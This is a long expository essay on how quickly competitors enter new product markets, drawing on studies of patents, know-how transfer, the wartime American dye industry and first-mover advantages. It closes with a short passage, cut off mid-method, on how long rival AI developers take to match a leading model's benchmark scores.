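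These estimates come from a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Gort and Konakayama used for the number of producers. Its steepness depends on one number, *s*, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 ÷ *s* years. So *s* is 0.32 for a climb of 13.8 years and 0.64 for a climb of 6.9 years. That means *s* rises by about 0.09 per decade, which is also the average increase that Van den Bulte reports for all the products together.

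The speed of household adoption thus took 34 years to double, while the entry interval halved about every 24 years. However, the two measures cover periods that hardly overlap. Competitors usually begin to enter a market while its sales are still low, so the entry interval may have ended before a product reaches 10% of its eventual owners. Van den Bulte's measure leaves out the years before that point, however long they lasted.

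| Study | What it measures | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Gort | First sale until competitors begin to enter | Almost 33 years to 3.4 |
| Vakratsas and colleagues | Pioneer's entry until a follower's entry | Shorter in newer categories |
| *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* | 10% to 90% of eventual household ownership | 13.8 years to 6.9 |
| Bayus | Time a personal computer product stays on sale | No shortening |

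Van den Bulte also examined why adoption had sped up. Three things could explain almost all the differences in speed among the 31 products: rising purchasing power together with the ups and downs of unemployment, changes in the population, and changes in the kinds of product on sale. No trend remained after accounting for these, so explaining the faster adoption did not require assuming that households had developed a greater taste for novelty.

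The kind of product affected how fast it spread. Personal computers and video recorders came in several competing standards early on, and such products spread faster than others once they had reached 5% of households. Because they appear only late in the data, they make adoption in general look faster in later years. Radios, televisions and cellular telephones, which needed large investments in broadcasting or networks, also spread faster after reaching 5%. Comparing old and new products without accounting for these differences would make some of their effect look like an effect of time.

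The same could be true of the entry interval. Comparing technical products with other products makes a simple version of this explanation unlikely, but those two classes are too broad to reveal the effect of something as specific as competing standards. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the fall to the easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, helped by the growth of markets, and they don't treat the passage of time as a cause either.

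## Why competitors may have entered sooner

Competitors would not necessarily enter sooner as the economy grew. Agarwal and Gort also considered the plausible case that the entry interval would lengthen.

A pioneer that already sells a lot gains more than a small rival does from any investment that cuts its cost per unit, so it has more reason to invest and may pull further ahead. Genesove (2006), in *The Dye Famine and its Aftermath*, calls this increasing dominance. It works against knowledge diffusion, the gradual spread of the first firm's know-how to other firms. An observer sees only the net result of the two, so if few competitors enter a market, the know-how may be spreading slowly, or it may have reached plenty of firms that see no chance of beating the incumbent.

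Products also became more technical, which should have made them harder to copy, and a pioneer could put up other barriers to rivals. VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, came out in May 1979, and its maker became the favored supplier to computer manufacturers. Poletti, Engelland and Ling cite this in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times* as an example of a barrier that worked for a few years. But the barrier affected how well competitors did without stopping them from entering. SuperCalc followed after nine months and Microsoft's Multiplan after 30.

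### Cheaper know-how and bigger markets

Agarwal and Gort argue that the easier transfer of knowledge and skills shortened the interval mainly by reducing the first mover's absolute cost advantage, which is the lower cost a pioneer has over a newcomer at any scale of output, for example because the newcomer doesn't know how to make the product. In Poletti and colleagues' account of the study, the other contributors besides market growth were faster communication, reverse engineering (working out how to make a product by examining it), a larger pool of potential entrants and more international markets.

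Know-how and market size both affect whether a newcomer enters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a newcomer would have to spend $1 million on trial and error before it could make a product, and could then expect a profit of $600,000. It would stay out. Either of two changes would lead it to enter, and on the same date. It could hire an engineer who had done the work before, halving the cost of learning, or the market could double, raising the expected profit to $1.2 million.

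Separating the effects of two possible causes requires products that differ in one but not the other. Such products are hard to find among 46 spread over a century in which markets, communications and the number of firms all grew. If measures of two causes had a correlation of 0.95 across the 46 products, the margin of error on each cause's estimated effect would be 3.2 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. The estimates would be about as imprecise as if there were only four or five products. The conclusion that easier transfer of knowledge mattered most is therefore less secure than the finding that the interval before competitors entered fell, which depends only on the dates.

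The fall itself looks a little firmer in the light of one more number. According to Poletti and colleagues, Agarwal and Gort's regression gave a decline of 0.0293 a year. If that meant years, it would add up to only three years over the century, so it must be a proportional rate, 2.9% a year. The averages for the start and end of the century imply 2.8%. The regression uses all the products, so the agreement makes it less likely that the pace is an accident of the two end groups. That helps because, by the same account, the 3.4-year average rests on just five products. (Poletti and colleagues date them to 1980–84, whereas Agarwal and Gort's own summary gives 1967–86.)

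The causes of faster entry, whatever they were, may have persisted after 1986. Poletti and colleagues searched new product announcements in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1985 to 2004 and found 630 products that were new to the world, of which 423 drew at least one imitator. The average time until the first imitator's announcement fell from 377 days in 1985 to 171 days in 2004, or about 4% a year. The mix of industries hardly changed, so a shift toward products that are easy to copy doesn't explain the fall. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because slow imitators had less time to appear for products announced near the end of the period. The times aren't comparable with Agarwal and Gort's, because the wait for one rival is shorter than the wait for a rush of them. The two rates of decline are also less alike than Poletti and colleagues think, because they compare their own figure of 0.031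 years per year with Agarwal and Gort's 0.0293, which is a proportion.

### What draws firms into a market

The full version of Gort and Konakayama's model starts with the potential producers that are not yet in the market, *N* − *n* of them. Multiplying that number by the chance *P* that any one of them enters during the year gives the expected number of entrants. Existing firms leave with some chance *X*, so net entry in year *t* is

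*E*ₜ = *P*ₜ(*N* − *n*ₜ₋₁) − *X*ₜ*n*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

where *u* is random variation. Gort and Konakayama took *N* to be the number of firms in the wider industry to which the product belonged, on the theory that firms enter markets close to what they already do.

The economics is in *P*. Leaving out the factors that turned out not to matter, it is

*P*ₜ = *α*₀ + *α*₁*n*ₜ₋₁ − *α*₂*S*ₜ₋₁

The middle term is the demonstration effect. In the last term, *S* is the industry's total output so far, as a share of its total output by the end of the period studied. *S* stands for the existing firms' accumulated experience and goodwill.

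Gort and Konakayama estimated the model on 58 yearly observations of six products: DDT (1944–52), streptomycin (1946–53), styrene (1955–65), television receivers (1946–55), transistors (1954–61) and cathode ray tubes (1948–59). In one version, *α*₀ is 0.028, *α*₁ is 0.0008 and *α*₂ is 0.041. With 40 firms in the market, an outsider's chance of entering in a given year is then about 5.6% when a tenth of the output has been produced and 1.9% when all of it has. On average across the six products, a 1% increase in the number of existing firms raised entry by 1.87%, and a 1% increase in accumulated experience lowered it by 2.88%.

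The model explains about three quarters of the variation in net entry. Firms tended to leave some time after output and prices fell short of their forecasts, because they were slow to give up on those forecasts.

By construction, the experience term rises toward 1 as the number of firms approaches its peak, so it could reflect anything else that changed over those years. Gort and Konakayama checked for this by adding the number of years left until the peak as a separate factor, and it explained nothing further.

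Gort and Konakayama's model uses patents only as a rough measure of technical change, which should help newcomers by making old experience less useful. The yearly number of patents had no detectable effect on entry. Gort and Konakayama thought the count was a poor measure because it gives trivial and important patents the same weight. They left out the few critical patents usually blamed for slow entry, although they knew these might have mattered in some of their markets. Their result therefore can't show whether a patent kept competitors out.

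The model leaves out Stage 1. If it applied there, the estimates above would give nearly three new firms in the first year, assuming one seller and 100 potential entrants. At that rate there would be no Stage 1, but competitors of the first phonograph record company did not arrive in large numbers until 1920. Something therefore keeps outsiders out early on, and it has largely gone by the time entry takes off.

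### Copying takes more than a blueprint

The most likely explanation is know-how. *Competitive Diffusion* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1993) models an industry whose firms differ only in how good their production technique is. A firm can look for a better technique through its own research or try to learn one from a firm that has it. Both cost money and either can fail. Earlier studies it cites found that some firms learned of a relevant technology more than a decade before others. Even after hearing of a technology, a firm still has much to learn before it can master it.

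If every firm has to work out the technique for itself, and its odds of success never change, the largest number succeed in the first year and fewer do in each year after that. If firms mostly copy each other, the technique spreads along the same kind of S-shaped curve as entry under the demonstration effect. In one of the paper's simulated industries, firms at first spend nothing on imitation and switch to it only after a few of them have discovered something.

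American railroads' switch from steam to diesel locomotives fits the copying pattern. Railroads first used diesels in 1925 and finished replacing steam in 1968. Jovanovic and MacDonald calculated the share of remaining steam locomotives that diesels replaced each year. That share rose almost throughout, as expected if railroads were learning from one another, and became erratic only when more than 99% of locomotives were diesels.

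Railroads went on buying new steam locomotives long after diesels were available, so the usual explanation for such delays, that firms don't want to scrap equipment that still works, doesn't explain this one. Cheaper fuel doesn't explain the switch either, because oil became about 15% more expensive relative to coal between 1940 and 1960, when most of the replacement took place. Jovanovic and MacDonald don't regard their calculation as proof. It also isn't direct evidence about entry, because the railroads used diesels rather than making them and the model has a fixed set of firms. Still, anyone could go and look at a diesel, and the knowledge that it was worth having seems to have taken decades to spread.

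Copying a technique usually takes much more than getting hold of a blueprint. Jovanovic and MacDonald conclude that a firm can therefore keep its lead for a long time without legal protection, and that removing a patent may not bring competitors any sooner. Patents and licenses would largely determine how fast a technique spreads if a blueprint were enough to copy it.

### When German dyes disappeared

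The First World War was a test of this for American makers of synthetic dyes. Before the war, German companies made between 83% and 88% of the world's dyes. Seven American firms made about 2%, mostly by finishing chemicals they bought from Germany. The British naval blockade then cut off German supplies. By the end of 1915, a price index for dyes and their ingredients was more than seven times its prewar level, adjusted for inflation.

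The number of American dye makers rose from 14 in December 1915 to 24 the following May and 81 by the 1917 census. Newcomers could hardly have hoped for a better opportunity, since the incumbents were gone and customers were desperate. Yet in 1917 the new industry was making only about a quarter of 508 dyes that had been discovered since 1875 and imported into the United States in 1914.

Genesove used the pattern of successes to estimate how fast know-how spreads. With the Germans absent, an American firm would make a dye if it expected the profit to exceed the cost of working out how to make it. Genesove used imports of the dye in 1914 as a measure of the profit, and the dye's age as a measure of how long knowledge about it had been circulating.

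A dye's age made no difference to whether Americans imported it in 1914, but it made a large difference to whether they could produce it in 1917. Each additional year since discovery raised the chance that they could by about one and a half percentage points. Higher prewar imports, a measure of market size, also raised the chance, and comparing the two effects shows how quickly the cost of developing a dye fell. If ten extra years help as much as a market ten times the size, then ten years must have cut that cost to a tenth. Genesove estimates that it fell by 19% to 25% for every year since discovery, so waiting about three years helped a newcomer as much as doubling the market.

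This estimate is useful for weighing Agarwal and Gort's two causes against each other, though it comes from one industry in unusual conditions. It also assumes that profit is proportional to the quantity imported, which ignores differences in profit margins. Genesove can't be sure whether this makes the estimate too high or too low. Older dyes were also more likely to be out of patent, so the spread of know-how may not be the only reason age helped competitors.

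The patents were of little use as instructions. They omitted catalysts, temperatures, pressures and timings, and some people claimed that German firms had taken out certain patents purely to mislead. In a later court case, a judge had a young chemist try to make a dye overnight by following the patent, but the dye came out too impure. Textbooks were no better. By one account, they were about ten years behind industrial practice.

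American dye makers succeeded when they got knowledge from people and firms that already had it. Du Pont, an explosives maker, agreed to pay a British dye company £25,000 a year for ten years for everything it knew. The British company had itself learned from a confiscated German plant. Du Pont's staff spent two months in England, and their reports included a 400-page memo of recipes. American firms also hired German companies' sales agents, and after the war Du Pont recruited about ten German chemists. It paid one of them $25,000 a year, about 50% more than the best-paid chemist at Bayer had earned before the war. The firms also needed their own laboratories to understand what they had bought. In 1917, nearly 9% of employees in the dye industry and its suppliers were chemists or engineers.

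German dyes later returned to the American market. For dyes that American firms were already making, a dye's age had no effect on whether buyers imported the German version again in 1923. The shortage of know-how seems to have made it harder for firms to start production, but not to have handicapped them once they had started. If this holds for other products, easier transfer of knowledge would have most of its effect in Stage 1, where Agarwal and Gort found the change.

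### Ideas passing between firms

Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, build the passing of know-how into a model of entry. A few innovators pay to develop a product. Every other potential producer waits until it picks up the idea from a firm that has it, whether by contact with the firm or by taking the product apart. If *k* firms out of *N* have the idea and *γ* measures how easily it passes, then

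d*k*/d*t* = *γk*(*N* − *k*)

This is the simplest demonstration-effect model with the exits removed. The mathematics is the same, but outsiders in this model need information rather than encouragement to enter. Counts of firms fit both explanations equally well, so they can't distinguish between them.

Jovanovic and Wang fitted the model to 18 American industries, including cars and personal computers, in the years before their shakeouts. The other 16 come from the 23 industries in Gort and Klepper's histories with enough data on prices and output. The estimates for cars and personal computers are surprisingly close, given that the two industries began 80 years apart. The last row of the table is derived from the estimated speeds.

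| | Cars, 1895–1910 | Personal computers, 1975–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number of makers (*N*) | 210 | 435 |
| Estimated makers at the start | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Speed of spread (*γN*), per year | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Years from 10% to 90% of the peak | 8.1 | 7.6 |

The speeds at which car makers and personal computer makers multiplied differ by no more than chance would often produce. If know-how moved much more easily by 1975 than in 1895, one might expect personal computer makers to have multiplied much faster. Two industries are weak evidence, and carmaking may have been easy to enter for its time, but the figures give reason not to assume that every part of the process sped up tenfold.

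The model also fits poorly for the products that most affect the trend. By the original dating, phonograph records had 33 years with little entry by competitors, then reached their peak number of makers within about five years. With a single rate of spread, such a slow start should lead to a slow climb. Something must therefore have changed around 1920, such as the product, the demand for it or the legal position. A gradual improvement in the flow of knowledge fits the century's averages better than it fits the history of phonograph records.

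Slower copying increases the reward for innovating. In the model, this brings in more innovators, but the loss from slower imitation outweighs the gain in all 18 industries. In an extended version of the model, imitators pay innovators for the idea. For cars, the best payment is between 7% and 17% of the value of the imitator's business, depending on whether imitators may resell the idea. For personal computers, it is between 6% and 13%. A common rule of thumb in licensing is 25% of the licensee's profits.

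### Patents and people who change employers

Jovanovic and Wang give several reasons for assuming, in their main analysis, that anyone may copy for free. Only about 18% of American firms that do research seek any patent protection. Patent owners take fewer than 1.5% of their patents to court, and 0.1% reach trial. The Selden patent caused a lot of litigation among early carmakers but did not much affect the industry's growth, and a court eventually overturned it. Makers of IBM-compatible computers found ways around IBM's rights.

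That evidence is about patents in general, and the model doesn't add to it. Even in the version with licensing, an idea spreads at the same speed for a given number of innovators, because a license only moves money from the imitator to the innovator. The model doesn't include owners who refuse to license at all, though such refusals are how a patent would lengthen Stage 1. Averages over all patents can also hide a few powerful ones, and those few would be likely to turn up in a study of 46 major products.

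But a single patent could hardly explain the longest waits. American patents lasted 17 years for most of the century, about half the 33-year wait for phonograph records, so an owner would have needed several in succession. The United States confiscated German dye patents in both world wars, yet Germany went on to dominate American patenting in chemicals. Genesove takes this as a sign of how much depended on people and organizations.

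If employees take know-how with them when they leave, rules about changing jobs should affect how fast competitors enter. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a rival for some period after leaving. Michigan banned such agreements in 1905, and Jovanovic and Wang argue that the state favored workers' freedom before then. The number of carmakers grew faster in Michigan, at an estimated speed of 0.68 a year against 0.46 in the rest of the country. At those rates, the number climbs from 10% to 90% of its peak in six and a half years in Michigan and nine and a half elsewhere. Michigan carmakers also produced unusually many spin-offs, which are firms founded by former employees of existing carmakers. But this evidence covers one state and one industry, and Michigan, which became the center of American carmaking, had other attractions for a new car company.

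Michigan reversed its ban on enforcing non-competes in 1985, which gave researchers a cleaner test. Jovanovic and Wang cite a 2009 study by Marx and colleagues, who compared inventors in Michigan with those in other states before and after the change. Inventors changed employers less often once non-competes could be enforced, and the effect was greatest for those with skills specific to their firm or a narrow technical specialty. Competitors would find these inventors' knowledge the hardest to get without hiring them.

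In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) studied legal changes across many states and found that making non-competes easier to enforce reduced innovation, especially for the most novel patents and the most innovative firms. A fall in the number of new firms can't explain the whole effect, and they think a reduced flow of knowledge is the more likely reason. Patents could have a similar effect, since an inventor who changes employers may not be free to use patented work at the new one.

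The evidence on non-competes compares places with different rules, or the same place before and after its rules changed. This evidence makes it plausible that competitors enter sooner when skilled people, or what they know, move more readily between firms. Agarwal and Gort's explanation also requires that such movement between American firms was much easier in 1980 than in 1900, and the evidence doesn't measure how large that change was.

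## What the interval measures and what it leaves out

Competitors can enter a market sooner when know-how passes more easily between firms. A firm may need less time to copy the product, more firms may be able to copy it, or the firms that could always have copied it may try sooner. Rivals may also have been working on the same product before anyone sold it. Agarwal and Gort measured only the years from the first sale to the start of entry, and very different combinations of these causes can produce the same interval.

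### Copying time and waiting time

A small model, meant only as an illustration, separates the time competitors spend copying from the time before any of them starts. Suppose that *N* firms are capable of making the product, and that each has the same chance *λ* of starting work on it in any given year. Once a firm starts, it needs *d* years to get its copy on sale. The mean interval is then

*T* = *d* + 1/(*Nλ*)

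The fraction is the average wait until the first firm starts. If three firms each have a 1% chance of starting in a given year, the chance that at least one starts that year is about 3%, so the average wait is about 33 years.

If copying takes no time at all, three capable firms that each have a 1% chance of entering the market in a given year produce an average interval of 33 years, and 29 such firms produce one of 3.4 years. The increase in the number of firms is therefore enough to reproduce the whole fall in Agarwal and Gort's averages, with copying no easier than before. Keeping three firms and raising each one's annual chance to nearly 10% also gives 3.4 years.

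| Copying time (*d*) | Capable firms (*N*) | Each firm's yearly chance of starting (*λ*) | Mean interval (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1% | 33 years |
| None | 29 | 1% | 3.4 years |
| None | 3 | 9.8% | 3.4 years |
| 31 years | 5 | 10% | 33 years |
| 1.4 years | 5 | 10% | 3.4 years |

The averages fit all the rows equally well. In the bottom two rows, only the copying speeds up, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that competitors follow faster than they used to.

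Copying takes time. If it took two years throughout the century, the waiting part of the interval fell from 31 years to 1.4, a factor of 22 rather than 10. If it took three years, the waiting part fell from 30 years to 0.4, a factor of 75. Assuming an extra year of copying barely changes the estimated wait for a product of 1900, but it more than triples the estimated change in the number of rivals or their readiness to act.

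The model is too simple in at least two ways. It gives the wait for one competitor, whereas Agarwal and Gort measured the wait for the start of a rush. It also holds *λ* constant. With 29 firms and a constant 1% chance, the first competitor comes after 3.4 years but the fifth only after nearly 19, so a rush requires *λ* to rise once a few firms are in the market, as it does under Gort and Konakayama's demonstration effect.

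Firms also watch each other before anyone has entered. In *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022) model firms that fear losing a market to a rival but can learn by letting another firm enter first. In their model, it is better to move first early on and second later. A firm's chance of entering would then depend on how long the market had been open and on what the other firms had done.

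### What would tell these cases apart

The most useful evidence would be the dates on which competitors began work. Suppose a product went on sale in 1900 and got its first competitor in 1930. If the competitor began work in 1928, 28 years passed before copying began, and copying took two. If it began in 1901, copying took 29 years. A trade directory would first list the competitor in 1930 in either case.

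A count of capable firms would help too. The intervals alone give only *N* multiplied by *λ*, since three firms with a 10% chance each produce the same wait as 30 firms with a 1% chance each. Gort and Konakayama's count of firms in the wider industry was a sensible stand-in for *N*, but some of those firms may not have known how to make the product.

The interval also leaves out failed attempts. If only one attempt in four succeeds, the average wait for a successful one is four times as long, and the record looks the same as if every attempt had succeeded but firms had been a quarter as willing to try.

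Even without other evidence, the spread of the intervals gives a clue to whether competitors copied a product or arrived by chance. Copying times for similar products should be fairly alike, while waits for a chance event vary widely. If three firms each had a 1% chance per year of launching a competing product, half of all products would have a competitor within 23 years, but one in ten would wait about 77 years or more.

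Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study found a mean Stage 1 of 9.8 years and a median of 7. In the model, these figures fit a copying time of about nine months and an average wait of nine years, either before or after the copying. This result is fragile, because a median of 8 years would have given a copying time of four years. The study's 25 products are also varied, and large differences in how hard they were to copy would produce the same skewed distribution.

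### How long copying took around 1980

Researchers had to ask firms to get a better answer. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study of this kind in 1981. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what copying the other 14 would involve.

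They measured imitation time from the start of the imitator's applied research to the first sale of its version. It therefore corresponds to *d* in the model and excludes the wait before that research began. Imitation time averaged about 70% of the time the innovator had taken. Imitation cost, including plant, equipment and the expense of starting production and marketing, averaged about 65% of the innovator's cost.

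Imitation time and cost varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or longer than the innovator. For one product in seven, the imitator spent at least as much as the innovator. In many of those cases, the innovator's patents didn't disclose know-how it had gained from making related products.

Mansfield and his colleagues also found that a competitor was more likely to appear within four years if the product was relatively cheap to imitate. The quantities in the model therefore aren't independent. Anything that makes copying easier probably also raises *λ*, because more firms will think it worth trying. Cheaper copying could then shorten the waiting part of the interval, even if a copying project took as long as before.

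Patents typically raised the cost of imitation only a little. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, gives the firms' estimates for 33 products. A patent added less than 20% to the cost for 23 of them but at least doubled it for six. In two other cases, firms thought a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because it would have forced them to reveal something they had kept secret.

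None of this gives copying time in years. The best source for that is the survey in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987). Research managers at publicly traded American companies received a questionnaire, and 650 of them answered, covering 130 lines of business. Each manager described what was typical for the industry, which made it easier to answer without revealing company secrets.

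One question to managers was how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. The table groups 129 lines of business by the median answer of the managers in each line for new products.

| Time needed | Major product, patented | Major product, unpatented | Typical product, patented | Typical product, unpatented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
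| Less than 6 months | 2 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 6 | 22 | 39 | 67 |
| 1 to 3 years | 64 | 89 | 72 | 39 |
| 3 to 5 years | 40 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| More than 5 years | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Not possible in time to matter | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Respondents usually estimated that copying a major product would take one to three years, whether or not it was patented. But in 44% of the lines of business, they said that copying a patented major product would take more than three years or would not be possible, compared with 12% for an unpatented one. This evidence suggests that patents slowed competitors in many industries, though by years rather than decades.

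These are opinions about typical cases, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Still, they fit reasonably well with what Mansfield found by asking about particular products.

### Comparing copying time with the entry interval

Levin and colleagues ran their survey in the early 1980s, so the survey's answers can be compared with the 3.4-year average for products from 1967 to 1986. If copying a major product took one to three years, it accounted for about 30% to 90% of that interval.

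Competitors also had to find out what to copy. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. A year of finding out followed by one to three years of copying makes two to four years, which leaves little room for capable firms to sit idle. (The managers may already have included some of the finding out in their answers, in which case there was more idle time.)

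By the 1970s and 1980s competitors seem to have started fairly promptly, so a further fall in the interval would have required faster copying or an earlier start. There is no survey for 1900, but copying may well have taken longer then, as the American dye makers' struggles during the First World War suggest. Even if copying an average product had taken ten years in 1900, it would have accounted for less than a third of the 33-year interval.

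The number of capable firms is harder to estimate. When Levin and colleagues asked how many firms could duplicate a major new product, the answer was three to five in 73 of the 129 lines of business and more than ten in only four. If that is right, the case with 29 capable firms is unrealistic for most industries, and a change in firms' readiness to act must explain more of the fall. If four firms are capable and copying takes two years, an interval of 3.4 years implies that each firm has about an 18% chance of starting in a given year, while an interval of 33 years implies a chance of less than 1%.

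However, the markets in Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study averaged about 13 firms each in Stage 1 alone. The two counts may differ because the surveyed managers were thinking of established competitors in their own line of business. A new market also draws start-ups and firms from other industries, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample underrepresents small new ventures. If such firms became more numerous over the century, the survey would not have captured the change.

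Competitors can enter a market quickly even when the product is hard to copy. Levin and colleagues list guided missiles among the products that were very costly to duplicate even though patents on them gave weak protection. Yet firms were quick to enter the missile market.

### Rivals that start before the launch

The interval begins with the first sale, but a competitor may have started work before then. If two companies pursue the same idea and one starts selling in March and the other in September, the interval is six months, even if each spent years on development. A company that started from nothing in March might need five years to copy the product, so the interval doesn't measure how long copying takes.

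When several firms are developing the same product, the interval can be short even if each works slowly and none copies another. Suppose that five firms each need five years on average, and that a firm still working is equally likely to finish in any month. After the first firm succeeds, the next success follows an average of 15 months later, because four firms are still trying. With ten firms, the average gap is under seven months, even though no firm works any faster.

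Competitors can also begin copying before the launch, because plans leak. In the same 1985 study, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a product goes on sale four years after that decision. A rival that hears of the plan after 18 months and needs 70% of the innovator's time, or 2.8 years, will have its version on sale about four months after the original. If it hears after 12 months, its version will go on sale about two months before the original.

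This example assumes that the rival knows enough to begin as soon as it hears of the project, and that it begins at once. That may often be untrue, because a rival learns much less from a decision to develop something than from the finished product. Still, the example shows how the interval can be a few months, or zero, even when copying takes nearly three years.

Direct evidence of parallel work is scarce, and the closest thing to it is very short gaps between competitors. In Poletti and colleagues' sample of product announcements, the first imitator appeared after 321 days on average and 91 days in the fastest case. The next imitator, if there was one, followed 115 days later on average and 26 days later in the fastest case. A company can hardly see a rival's product, decide to compete, and develop and announce its own version in 26 days, so it must already have been working on one, either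 in response to the original product or independently.

Fast copying may explain the longer gaps. Many of the products were foods, soaps or cosmetics, which a competent manufacturer may be able to copy in months. Poletti and colleagues left out drugs and cars because competitors can learn what is coming from clinical trials and advance publicity, so their sample omits two industries where competitors are especially likely to start work before the launch.

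The pioneer is also hard to identify when several firms launch at nearly the same time. Lieberman and Montgomery note that researchers often classify several such firms as first movers because nobody can fix the exact entry dates. The two personal computers of 1974 are an example. In such a market, it makes little sense to measure how long competitors took to copy the first product.

### What the pioneer keeps after competitors arrive

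The interval ends when competitors enter in numbers, regardless of how good their products are or whether anyone buys them. It leaves out what happens afterwards. In the spreadsheet market, VisiCalc's ties with computer makers kept it ahead of its first two competitors, although Poletti and colleagues consider both better products.

Lotus 1-2-3, which combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database, came out in January 1983, 44 months after VisiCalc. Lotus advertised it on television, and customers began asking for it by name. 1-2-3 soon overtook VisiCalc, and Lotus later bought the company behind VisiCalc and withdrew the product. Microsoft launched Excel as a direct competitor to 1-2-3 in October 1987 and later overtook Lotus. VisiCalc's lead was nine months if measured to the first competitor, but at least 44 months if measured to the time when a rival overtook it.

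Research managers seem to have viewed their advantages in much the same way. Levin and colleagues asked them to rate how well various methods protected an innovation's competitive advantage, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). "Learning curve" here means the fall in a firm's costs as it gains production experience.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales or service efforts | 5.59 | 4.55 |
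| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Patents to secure royalties | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |

Patents and secrecy work mainly by keeping copies off the market. Good service, an established sales force and lower production costs still help after copies appear, and the managers rated these advantages above patents and secrecy for protecting products. Drugs were the only heavily surveyed industry in which most managers thought product patents were more effective than any other method.

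The managers' answers also suggest that copying and competing are different things. Managers in industries where duplication took a long time were hardly more likely than others to rate lead time or the learning curve as effective. Levin and colleagues find this reasonable, because a head start can pay off even when duplication is quick and cheap.

By the 1990s, secrecy had become much more important for products. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey with responses from 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States. The laboratories gave the share of recent innovations that each method had effectively protected, rather than rating each method. Secrecy and lead time ranked highest overall, and patents ranked lowest in most manufacturing industries. Makers of computers, communications equipment, steel, and cars and trucks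 relied mainly on lead time.

Poletti and colleagues found that competitors arrived sooner during the same years that secrecy rose, even though more secrecy should slow them down. Firms may have turned to secrecy because imitation was getting faster, or other changes may have outweighed the effect of secrecy. The surveys used different questions and can't settle which explanation is right. As Cohen and colleagues point out, they also don't show how much money each method protects, because patents that cover a tenth of a firm's innovations may cover nearly all of their value.

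Lead time also tended to go together with sales, service and manufacturing ability in the 1994 answers. A firm that gets to market early may gain little if it can't make or sell enough of the product.

Pioneers can keep a larger market share even in businesses that are easy to enter. Any financial company could offer a nearly identical money market mutual fund, but in a study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, the first fund of a given type had an average share of 29%, the second 19% and the third 6%. In Trondheim, Norway, the first discount grocery chain kept an advantage in customers' perceptions even though the chains' stores were much alike.

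Such leads usually shrink. Several studies that Lieberman and Montgomery review found that the pioneer's extra share declines over time, especially under competition. Profit holds up less well than share, because pioneers eventually have higher costs than followers. At the start, by contrast, Agarwal and Gort think an absolute cost advantage protected early producers. Price and advertising also tend to affect results more than order of entry does, so a follower with enough money can often catch up. Poletti and colleagues cite Golder and Tellis's finding that the pioneer was still the market leader in only about one product category in ten.

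Some of the apparent advantage may come from the kind of firm that enters early. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) describes research by Klepper and Simons on American television makers. They found that larger and more experienced firms, including former radio makers, entered earlier than others and went on to dominate the industry. These firms might have done well whenever they entered. In the hard disk industry, early entry helped only firms with strong technology, and early entrants with weak technology were less likely to survive than other firms, including late entrants.

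Missing data bias the results in the same direction. Records of an industry often begin with the first firm that succeeded, so they omit pioneers that failed earlier. If researchers then count the first successful firm as the pioneer, pioneering looks safer than it was.

A pioneer's lead lasts much longer when technology changes slowly, because the pioneer can use the extra years to improve the product and cut costs. When technology changes quickly, a later entrant can build on newer technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old. Fosfuri and colleagues report that several studies agree on this, including one of security software that found no first-mover advantage. In fast-moving industries, a competitor may therefore equal or defeat the pioneer soon after entering the market.

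A firm can still stay ahead in a fast-moving industry by repeatedly being first. Samsung did so in DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, which improves in distinct generations. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had a dominant share and little price competition, and spent them on getting to the next one early. Competitors followed each time, so a record of their entry into any one generation would show a short lead, even though Samsung remained the leader for years.

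## How long rival AI developers take to match a new model

The matching lag is the time from one AI model's release until another developer's model reaches the same measured capability. People who follow AI usually want to know how soon a rival's model will be as good as the best one, and the entry interval doesn't measure how good competitors' products are.

Most published figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, according to an earlier Epoch analysis. Both averages depend on what counts as a match, and a modest change in that definition can add two months.

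### Turning test scores into months

To tell when one model matched another, Epoch needs a single score for each. AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, but they rarely test models from 2023 and 2026 on the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore uses results from more than 50 benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

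Epoch then measures the lag in four steps:

1. Pick a day and find the followers' best score up to that day.
2. Look back for the last time the leading model was no better than that.
3. Count the days since then.
4. Do the same for every other day in the period and take the average.

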